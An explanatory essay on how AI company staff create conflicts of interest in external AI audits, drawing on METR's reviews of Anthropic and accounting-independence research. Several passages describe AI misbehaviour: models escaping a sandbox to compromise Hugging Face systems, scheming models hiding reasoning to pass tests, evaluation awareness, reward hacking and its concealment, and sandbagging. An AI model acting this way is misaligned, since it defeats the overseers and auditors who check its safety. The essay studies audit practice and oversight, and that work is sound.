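# Conflicts of interest when AI company staff assist external audits, and secondments and staff exchanges as a remedy

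## What is an external AI audit, and why does it need the company's own staff?

An external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an assessment of its AI systems or safety practices by an organisation that the company does not own or run. Most such audits concern the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. Customers, insurers and governments want to know whether the safeguards these companies describe exist and work, but they cannot easily check because much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to read. An auditor examines this evidence under an agreement with the company and publishes a conclusion that others can use. Here, "auditor" means anyone who does this work, including groups that call themselves evaluators or assessors.

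The people who best understand the material an auditor examines work for the company. They built the models, ran the tests and wrote the documents, so an auditor who refuses their help will misread much of the evidence. But any evidence they give comes from interested parties, because their pay, careers and reputations depend in part on what the auditor concludes.

### Audits, tests and auditors

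In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe two tasks for auditors. Auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims, and they assess its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the company's own policies and applicable regulations. Both tasks require access to non-public information. The paper proposes four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a single system. At level four, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

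An internal audit is the same kind of check, done by the company's own employees. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside non-profit evaluator, reviewed the same report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders can offer independent methods, special expertise and a fresh perspective.

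Testing a finished model through its public interface is much narrower. The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, and the company has to supply little more than an account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that most third-party evaluation has looked roughly like this, with the tester reaching one or more checkpoints (saved copies of a model) through a programming interface. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued against relying on such testing because a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can establish that a model behaves in a certain way but has little evidence of why.

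Embedded evaluation is a form of external audit in which an employee of the auditor works temporarily inside the AI company. The employee has access close to that of the company's own risk staff but takes direction from the auditor. Several such postings began in 2026. One of them, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), places six people inside OpenAI for four months.

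Auditors work for non-profits, commercial firms or government institutes. Non-profits such as METR have done some of the best-known work. Brundage and colleagues also want commercial firms to do audits, and their co-authors include staff of UL Solutions, a product-testing business, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Some evaluators are also vendors. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour by models, offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed early on that testers should return at intervals across a model's life, for instance when a model in training overtakes the best existing one. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government evaluators can also lack adequate access. IAPS, the policy institute that published *Evaluation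 Awareness*, listed CAISI with METR and Apollo Research as evaluators short of the time and model access that rigorous testing takes.

Some people took METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits, so METR published a clarification that it had audited neither. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. Its access was also too limited. The GPT-4 testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI eventually released. These reasons make a useful test of what counts as an audit, and many exercises called audits would fail at least one part of it. METR still calls its published assessments of company reports "reviews".

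### Conflicts of interest and independence

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could bias a judgment that others rely on, even if it doesn't. For example, an engineer who owns company shares and tells an auditor that a safety monitor works well has a conflict of interest even if the claim is true. Auditors can also have conflicts if they hope for another contract or a job with the company.

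Financial auditors have long distinguished between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Independence in fact means being free of bias, while independence in appearance means that a reasonable, informed outsider would see the auditor as free of bias. Someone whose partner works at the audited company may be unbiased and still lack independence in appearance. Admiration for the team under review may also bias an auditor who appears independent because their disclosure form lists no conflicts.

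Outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, so rules on independence tend to cover things they can check. A typical example is the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. Its signatories ask for "meaningfully independent" evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate possible conflicts. At a minimum, they say, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. These conditions apply to the auditor and do not address the interests of the company employee who answers the auditor's questions.

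### Why auditors moved beyond the finished model

That employee would matter much less if testing a finished model were enough. Until recently, companies often handed over the final checkpoint shortly before release and left the auditor to test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this approach misses too much.

Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a new model internally, often long before the public sees it. A misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) might set up unauthorized copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Testers can't learn by prompting a model whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs, or what staff do when it behaves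 oddly. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can also make test results misleading. Apollo Research (2026) told policymakers that a model that has this ability and is capable of deception could look harmless in every test and act differently once deployed.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check just before public release would have come too late to prevent this.

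Apollo Research has a further argument, about training itself, and this one is more speculative. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) the worry is scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues misaligned goals while concealing its intentions or abilities from its developers. A scheming model would get past tests of its final version only if two things were both true:

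- It chooses its moments well, and does nothing visibly egregious while its developers have effective oversight.
- Nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

If either fails, testers can in principle catch the model at the end. Looking at earlier checkpoints therefore helps only if scheming was easier to see earlier. For example, a model might reason openly about gaming its training halfway through, then stop showing that reasoning after further training. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this but thinks the scenario is likely. It also acknowledges that no one has yet seen a scheming model emerge from real training.

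There is some evidence that a model's habits can shift a great deal within one training run. Charnock and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's o3, where the rate of outputs mentioning that the model might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. But this example shows only a rise, and the argument depends on a habit that rises and then disappears. Internal use and procedures are stronger grounds for the case against final-model testing, because they don't depend on such a pattern.

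All of these arguments are reasons for auditors to look beyond the finished model to unfinished models, training data, monitoring systems and the decisions of the people who run them. That makes auditors more dependent on the company's staff, because a finished model is about the only evidence an outsider can examine without much explanation. Apollo Research, which wants outsiders to do this work, concedes that developers have far more context and expertise on their own training runs than third parties could feasibly build up.

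### What the staff supply

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three channels of evidence: infrastructure (direct use of the company's systems), documentation and personnel. They expect most embedded assessments to need all three, partly so that auditors can check each against the others. Auditors need staff because the people who build and run safety systems know things that nobody wrote down, including where they see gaps. By attending a meeting, an auditor can also learn that a team makes decisions differently from the way its written process describes. But how much an auditor depends on staff, rather than on documents or system access, varies a lot with what the auditor is trying to learn.

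An auditor needs to know which models and training runs exist. This is public knowledge for released models, but companies also build models purely for their own use, and these can escape outside evaluation altogether if only a planned public launch triggers it. An auditor could find many of them through internal documents and access to the computing systems, but confirming that everything on a list exists doesn't show whether anything is missing. Records of computing use may not show this either, since METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track it. The auditor then needs someone to state that there is nothing else. A formal statement of this kind is called an attestation.

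*How to get a model's best performance.* A model's score depends on which tools it has, how long it may work, and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators call the search for the best set-up elicitation. An outsider with good access can do much of this alone, but the resulting score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could reliably do software tasks of an hour or more in a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples, although Anthropic had found frequent errors on much shorter tasks. The company's elicitation logs would show what its staff tried and what scores they got, but an auditor would have to ask the staff whether they know of a better method that was never logged.

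Evidence about how safeguards have performed sits in incident reports, agent logs, evaluation transcripts, chat channels and board minutes. An auditor with a company laptop and permission to search could in principle find these records alone, but in practice usually needs someone to say where they are. A newcomer may not know the internal name of a monitoring project, or that a set of logs is incomplete. METR and the research group Redwood Research, even while on site at OpenAI, had to ask how the datasets they were analysing had been produced, and then request a fuller set of transcripts. Still, help with finding records is probably the form of staff help that better system access could most easily replace.

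An auditor can find a test result in the company's documents, but needs context to judge whether the result is surprising and whether the test measured what its title suggests. During its 2025 review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors against MALT, METR's own dataset of model behaviours. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR concluded that it would learn little from the test, because the behaviours in MALT did not closely match those Anthropic was monitoring for. The advice may well have been sound, and METR could have reached the same view from a detailed specification of the monitors, but staff of the audited company still helped an auditor decide not to run a test.

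Auditors who have the underlying evidence can challenge a company's interpretation of it without insider knowledge. Anthropic had trained a model against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, and wanted to show that the model had not just learned to hide it. Its main evidence was that mentions of reward hacking in the model's written reasoning fell at the same rate as the hacks in its code. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide its hacking. METR found this evidence unconvincing, replying that it is not obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide.

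Staff are often an auditor's only source on what the developers tried and dropped. Suppose reward hacking gets bad enough in the middle of a training run to hold up progress. The developers can fix the faulty scoring and restart from a point before the trouble began, or they can add training data that "overwrites" the unwanted behaviour. The two finished models might look much alike in tests, though only the first fix removes the cause. Apollo Research worries about many such repairs in succession. Each may be reasonable, but a team that keeps adjusting the training until the warning signs go away is in effect training the model not to show them. An auditor with system access might see that a run branched, but not what worried the team that day. Apollo Research proposes a common protocol under which developers log what they saw at each branch and what they did about it. It calls this a process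 review, and thinks it would expose less intellectual property than an inspection of training data. Auditors would still rely on the staff who write the log.

### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

METR's review of the sabotage report shows these dependencies in a real case. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It based this argument on three general claims: the models were unreliable at long and complex tasks, they could not reliably hide their reasoning when they took on such tasks, and they were unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions.

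On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft, along with the redactions it planned for the public version. They could talk in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research about tests Apollo had run on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

Some of the evidence already existed in writing. METR received the full report, a draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below an autonomy threshold in its safety policy.

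Other evidence came as written answers. METR drew up an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its analysis would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each, with a brief explanation. Several are things that only an insider could know. For example, METR assumed that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, that nobody had caught the model underperforming on purpose at any point in training, and that METR's access was enough to draw out performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. The list also included a catch-all assumption that Anthropic was not holding back anything else a researcher would consider essential. METR asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available inside the company, so that employees could see what their employer had told the reviewers. The answers are still confidential.

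To check those answers, METR asked for structured interviews with employees who had not seen the company's responses. Someone who had read the official answers might simply repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very weak check on a ten-part questionnaire.

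The most instructive episode concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning, and anyone who monitors the chain of thought loses much of the evidence. On the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that it had applied only negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The corrected answer contributed to one of METR's more serious criticisms, that Opus 4 might have misaligned goals without ever stating them.

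The first answer was apparently wrong, but nothing in METR's account suggests that it was dishonest, and someone at Anthropic seems to have believed it. The error came to light because METR asked a follow-up question and the company's own staff checked, not through a document or an interview. The process corrected a false assurance, but this depended on METR knowing which answer to question and on staff reporting a finding they had every reason not to want.

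In other cases, METR had to rely on what Anthropic shared. It asked how Anthropic had estimated the growth in "effective compute" between models. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic shared some of its method and later gave more detail, but METR could not directly verify the estimates, even though they were relevant to how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor.

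METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, in part because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR also confirmed that the public version of Anthropic's report marked every redaction, and judged the redactions reasonable on balance. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication and asked for no changes. METR (2026) has since reviewed part of a later Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and again published an account of how the review proceeded.

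### Gathering evidence from four companies

The 2025 review began with a document that Anthropic had written. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR set the questions itself and put them to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report covered each company's internal use of AI rather than any one model, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

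Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information on what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR collected much of this information through a detailed questionnaire it had designed, and Charnock and colleagues note that the answers included information missing from the public record. METR also spoke to staff, who could describe practical history that can't be learned from a finished model. An Anthropic employee, for instance, said the company had defended against reward hacks mainly by strengthening the training environments. METR also used its own tests of the shared models and of public ones, the companies' published documentation, and the findings of a separate exercise in which it had attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems from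 the inside.

An auditor that asks four companies the same questions can follow up when one company's answer differs from the other three, but it still relies on their staff. Company employees filled in the questionnaire, and METR depended on each company to say which of its internal models was the most capable. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and its public report included only the non-public information that the companies had approved for disclosure.

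## How does relying on company staff create conflicts of interest?

Company staff and auditors can distort an audit without lying, because their private interests affect what they notice, ask about and think worth mentioning.

### Five threats from accounting

Accountants have worked on this problem for decades. The international ethics code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists five threats to an accountant's judgment. The table applies each threat to an AI audit, with invented examples.

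| Threat | What it means | A company employee | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways someone's judgment | A researcher who owns shares calls a gap in monitoring minor | An evaluator softens a criticism because the company will soon decide whether to renew its access |
| Self-review | Someone fails to judge properly work that they or their organisation did earlier | The engineer who designed a monitor explains how well it works | An evaluator assesses a testing procedure that it helped to design last year |
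| Advocacy | Someone promotes a position so far that they lose objectivity | The main author of a company's risk report answers questions about that report | An evaluator who has praised the company's openness in public learns that it withheld something |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic or too accepting | An employee vouches for a friend's results without looking at them | After months with a team, an evaluator takes its word on things they would once have checked |
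| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively | An employee who saw managers punish a colleague for talkativeness gives very short answers | A company hints that a harsh report would end the relationship |

A single circumstance can create several threats at once. If an auditor also sells monitoring software to the company, it has money at stake and may end up judging its own product.

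When a threat is too great, IESBA's code gives the accountant three options: remove its cause, apply safeguards that make it acceptable, or turn down the work. These options suit auditors better than employees. An auditor can decline an engagement, but if the engineer who built a monitor steps aside, there may be nobody else who can explain it.

The code also binds accountants who work inside companies, and it has sections on pay linked to financial reporting and on pressure to break the rules. A finance manager who gives figures to an auditor may therefore have professional duties as well as duties to an employer. An engineer who answers an AI auditor's questions usually does not belong to a profession with such a code.

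Rules on an auditor's own finances can be strict. The Financial Reporting Council's *ES 2 (Revised)*, a UK standard that has since been replaced, held that no safeguard was enough if someone who could influence an audit owned shares in the audited company. If that company was a bank, the standard treated even an auditor's mortgage with it as an unacceptable intimidation threat once the payments were seriously in arrears. Nothing similar applies to the company staff who help an AI auditor, and a ban on shareholders would probably exclude most of the staff whose help is worth seeking.

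### How an employee's interests affect the evidence

Suppose an auditor asks whether a company's monitoring system has ever failed to flag an AI agent that was working around its restrictions. The employee who answers knows of three such cases, each of which a colleague noticed by chance and nobody entered in the incident log. The employee could describe all three, but they could also truthfully say that the log contains no such failures, or mention some early problems that the team has since fixed. They might not even think of the three cases, having long ago dismissed them as minor bugs. Only the full description gives the auditor an accurate picture, but the employee could give any of the other answers without lying.

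Company shares give the employee a reason to prefer one of the milder answers. I think this is more likely to make the employee set a slightly higher bar for what is worth raising, which the three cases don't meet, than to make them decide to hide something.

People who built or approved the monitor have a different problem because they have already taken a side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, describe two ways this can change what a person believes. People tend to bring their beliefs into line with a position they have defended, to avoid seeing themselves as hypocrites. They also recall the arguments they made more easily than the arguments against. So an engineer who has spent a month writing the case that a model is safe to release will remember that case easily when the auditor calls, and will have to work harder to remember the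 doubts. A manager who approved the release may sincerely consider the monitor's blind spots settled, because the company discussed them and accepted the risk, and so might never mention them to the auditor.

Fear of losing their jobs can affect even employees who own no shares and didn't help build the system being audited. A nervous employee answers only the literal question, asks for the next one in writing, or checks with the legal department first. They may also hold back facts that the company would be willing to release, because they don't know which ones are sensitive. Some of this caution is proper, since companies have secrets and customer data to protect, but an auditor can't easily tell whether an employee is refusing for a legitimate reason or out of fear.

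Specific questions help, as METR's follow-up to Anthropic did in 2025, but auditors often can't ask them until staff have said roughly where a problem lies.

### What the auditor has at stake

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman and colleagues, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) pointed out that companies hire, pay and can fire their own financial auditors, although the auditors are supposed to serve shareholders and the public. AI auditors are in a similar position even when they charge nothing, because they depend on the company for access. They also have fewer alternatives than a large accounting firm, which has many other clients if it loses one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a good part of what it studies.

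An evaluator's wish to keep its access is hard to resist partly because there are respectable reasons for it. The evaluator can reason that if it publishes a harsh criticism and the company cuts off its access, nobody will check the next, more dangerous model. This may be true, but the same reasoning applies to next year's criticism, and an evaluator that always accepts it will never publish anything the company strongly dislikes.

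Fees and job prospects are more familiar sources of conflict. Fees matter mainly to the auditor's organisation, while a possible job at the company matters to individual evaluators, who may deal every day with the people who would decide whether to hire them.

Friendship can bias an auditor even when no money is involved. According to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, people worry less about harming a statistical victim than a known one. An evaluator may therefore worry more about embarrassing an engineer they have lunch with than about the unknown people a faulty monitor might one day harm.

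Auditors can also adopt the company's view of what is normal. For example, an evaluator might join a team that reads 5% of its agents' transcripts by hand and considers this generous because it believes other companies read less. At first the evaluator questions whether 5% is enough. Three months later, they check only whether the team really reads 5%. Two of the biases IESBA lists could contribute: anchoring, in which a person judges later information too much by the first figure they heard, and groupthink, in which a group discourages individual criticism.

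This last kind of bias is particularly hard to detect because it looks a lot like expertise. An evaluator who has spent months learning why the team reads only 5% does understand the company better than a newcomer would, but over those same months they have also come to see the figure as ordinary.

### What the money might come to

Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee holds $4 million of company equity. An audit finding that cut the company's value by 2% would cost that person 0.02 × $4 million = $80,000. The employee doesn't usually decide whether the finding appears, but their answers to the auditors can affect its chances. If a frank answer raises the chance of the finding from 10% to 35%, the expected cost of being frank is 0.25 × $80,000 = $20,000.

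Suppose an evaluator sees a 10% chance of getting a job at the company that would pay $300,000 a year more than their current one, and would expect to stay for three years. The prospect is worth 0.10 × $900,000 = $90,000. If a harsh report would cut the chance to 5%, writing it would cost the evaluator $45,000 in expectation. That is more than the employee's $20,000, even though the evaluator owns no shares and would have nothing to enter on a form that asks about investments.

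The same equity can also give the employee a reason to disclose the flaw. Suppose that, if undisclosed, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing an incident that would cut the company's value by 15%. The employee's expected loss from silence is 0.20 × 0.15 × $4 million = $120,000, which is more than the full $80,000 cost of the finding. On these numbers, a selfish employee should disclose the flaw, provided that doing so prevents the incident and that they wouldn't have sold the shares before it happened.

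However, the 20% is the employee's own guess. An employee who would rather not raise the problem may find 2% just as plausible, which lowers the expected loss from staying silent to $12,000. Much of the harm from financial interests may come from biasing employees' estimates of how serious a problem is, before they consider whether to mention it.

Calculations like these leave out most of what people care about. An employee with $4 million may hardly notice $80,000, but may dread telling a close colleague that their monitor doesn't work. Many employees would feel guilty about hiding a danger and take pride in careful work. Missing a flaw that later caused a disaster could ruin an auditor's reputation. A company might also prefer to hire the evaluator who wrote the toughest report, and then hoping for a job would encourage rigour.

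### Should safety staff hold equity?

Equity makes up a large part of pay at leading AI companies, including for people who assess risk. Critics argue that those people should refuse it, or that their employers should pay them in cash. In their view, someone who judges whether a model is safe to release shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by saying no. Equity may influence employees without their noticing, because people are poor judges of their own motives. Outsiders can't check those motives, but they could check whether someone holds equity, so staff without it would be easier to believe.

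Staff who keep their equity defend doing so in several ways. Some think their surroundings distort their judgment far more than money does, because their friends and colleagues share a view of AI and their job gives them status. Some plan to give most of the money away, though a donor also wants the shares to be worth more. A shareholder who argues internally for a costly precaution may also be more persuasive than someone with nothing at stake, because the shareholder can tell colleagues that they would all lose money together.

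If safety staff gave up their equity and got nothing in return, safety work would pay much less than work on making models more capable. Companies would then struggle to attract good researchers who care about both safety and money.

The point about surroundings seems right to me, but it supports dealing with both sources of bias. Paying safety staff the same total compensation entirely in cash would largely solve the recruitment problem. They would still depend on the company for a salary, and the change would not affect the engineers and executives whom auditors also need to question. Executives tend to have both the most equity and the most control over what an auditor sees.

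### Experiments on unconscious bias

Moore and colleagues tested how much it matters whom an auditor works for. Their subjects were 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as how to treat research costs. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it.

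Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Each auditor judged five cases, so the difference amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. It was statistically significant (p = .037), but individual auditors varied a great deal. When the researchers asked what the right accounting would be, the answers differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

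Moore and colleagues also varied the order of the questions, so that some auditors had to work out the right accounting for themselves before judging the company's version. This made no significant difference, though it might have been expected to keep them objective, since financial auditors normally just decide whether to accept what the client proposes. The result is mildly discouraging for AI auditors who hope to stay objective by forming their own view before they read the company's report.

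The experiment was limited because the cases were hypothetical, nobody's job or fee depended on the answers, and the researchers deliberately chose borderline accounting. The participants were also unusually wary. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Real clients might therefore influence auditors more than the imaginary ones did.

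A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the position of a company employee, who speaks for an employer and then has to give an honest answer. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. Each agent gave a public report on its value, then a private estimate that only the experimenter saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if the private estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The private estimates were still biased towards the client's side, which suggests that the agents believed what they had said in public, although $3 is a weak incentive to be accurate. A third experiment, which varied how close the agent was to the client, also found that acting as an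 advocate biased people's later private judgments.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had described a similar result in an earlier article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that students who played the seller's auditors in a simulated sale valued the company 30% higher than the other groups did, despite a reward for accuracy. According to Martin's summary for accountants, the article also concluded that very little ambiguity is enough to bias people's judgments, and that they can't remove the bias by trying. AI audits involve plenty of ambiguity, because nobody has settled how many transcripts a company should read or how reliable a monitor should be. The article also warned that disclosing a conflict might make the person who discloses it more biased. If so, the disclosures that the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories ask for may help readers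 less than the signatories hope.

Expert witnesses show the same tendency. In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Accountants are humans too*, accounting experts estimated the loss from a broken contract. Their estimates tended to favour whichever side had retained them, although their professional code required independence. A court can at least hear from two experts with opposing biases, but in an AI audit the employee and the auditor will often both benefit from a mild report, so their biases do not offset each other.

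None of these experiments involved AI evaluators or the staff who help them. The results make it reasonable to expect unconscious bias in AI audits, but we can't estimate its size from them.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, an external auditor, during the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

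A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each described the dismissal on social media. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

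Wang's case had no direct connection with auditors. OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had received this access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. It says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. The letter also says that while the Hugging Face investigation was under way, OpenAI was still writing its policies for it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

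OpenAI disputes this account. According to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter describes. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the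 letter's recommendations, including keeping the promise to let outside auditors in. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, and the three researchers can report only what the company told them. OpenAI may have good reasons it can't discuss publicly. A company also has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, or it would soon stop showing secrets to auditors. But the claim that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator leaves open whether that work was part of the complaint.

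In either case, the next employee who deals with METR has a reason to be careful. They know that the last person in the role lost his job and believes it was because of how he did it, but they don't know what he is supposed to have done wrong. Korbak and colleagues, who are hardly neutral witnesses, fear that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured whether staff became less candid. The group asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. This seems sensible whoever is right about the dismissals, because clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and the people it asks to talk to auditors.

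The letter also shows how closely auditors and company staff can be connected. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI. An evaluator from either organisation could have found that a former colleague now worked for the company being audited.

### Don't safety staff want problems found?

One might object that many safety staff took the job because they worry about AI, and that an outside auditor is often their best ally. If a safety team has argued for months that a monitor needs more staff, the company may finally fund them after a critical audit.

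There is evidence for this view. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on slowing down the development of the most advanced AI. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 of them were from OpenAI. A slowdown could well reduce the value of their shares, so equity doesn't determine what employees are prepared to say. Anthropic's staff also reported evidence against their company's case during METR's 2025 review.

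I think the objection is right about motives but too optimistic about their effects. People who want problems found may still be reluctant to have their own mistakes found. A researcher may be delighted to show an auditor that a model behaves deceptively, but much less keen to show that the monitor they designed would have missed it. The agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues had a reason to be accurate and were still biased. Auditors also need to talk to people outside the safety teams, such as those who run the training and computing systems, many of whom took the job for other reasons.

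Staff who welcome an audit can also bias the evidence by making the company look worse than it is. A team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate the problem it works on, and someone who lost an internal argument may hope the auditor will reopen it. An auditor who treats all internal criticism as reliable because it goes against the company's interest may end up taking sides in an office dispute.

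Employees who volunteer through an open call, like the one Anthropic posted for METR's interviews, are likely to be comfortable talking to auditors. Those who fear losing their jobs, or who approved the decision in question, are much less likely to come forward, so auditors also need to be able to choose whom they interview.

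## How do current embedded assessments handle these conflicts?

AI companies agreed to the embedded assessments of 2026 voluntarily, so private contracts settle what evaluators may see, who pays them and what they may publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 offers a yardstick for judging those contracts. Its signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should keep editorial control and be independent of AI companies, with no ties of ownership or other significant business and no reward that depends on their findings.
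2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
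4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that would survive a harsh report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Most of these conditions address a threat on the accountants' list. The rules on ownership, business and payment address self-interest, and protection from lawsuits addresses intimidation. Embedding several organisations helps with familiarity, because one team may question company habits that another has come to accept. The letter calls for candid conversations with employees, but it protects only the evaluators from retaliation.

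Two of the conditions are also in tension. An evaluator with a senior employee's access sees more trade secrets, so the company can reasonably want to keep more out of the report.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. A team from METR had started to receive it by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It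 wants outsiders to study the unpublished material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

METR had previously worked under weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, relying solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they clarified some wording and improved some methodology after Anthropic's comments, but changed none of their conclusions.

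A reviewer who knows that a company can veto a report has a reason to keep it acceptable, even if the company never uses that power. If the company does block a report, the public may never hear of the review. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over the new team's reports. It can still require the team to remove some sensitive information, but METR can say publicly that this has happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed information.

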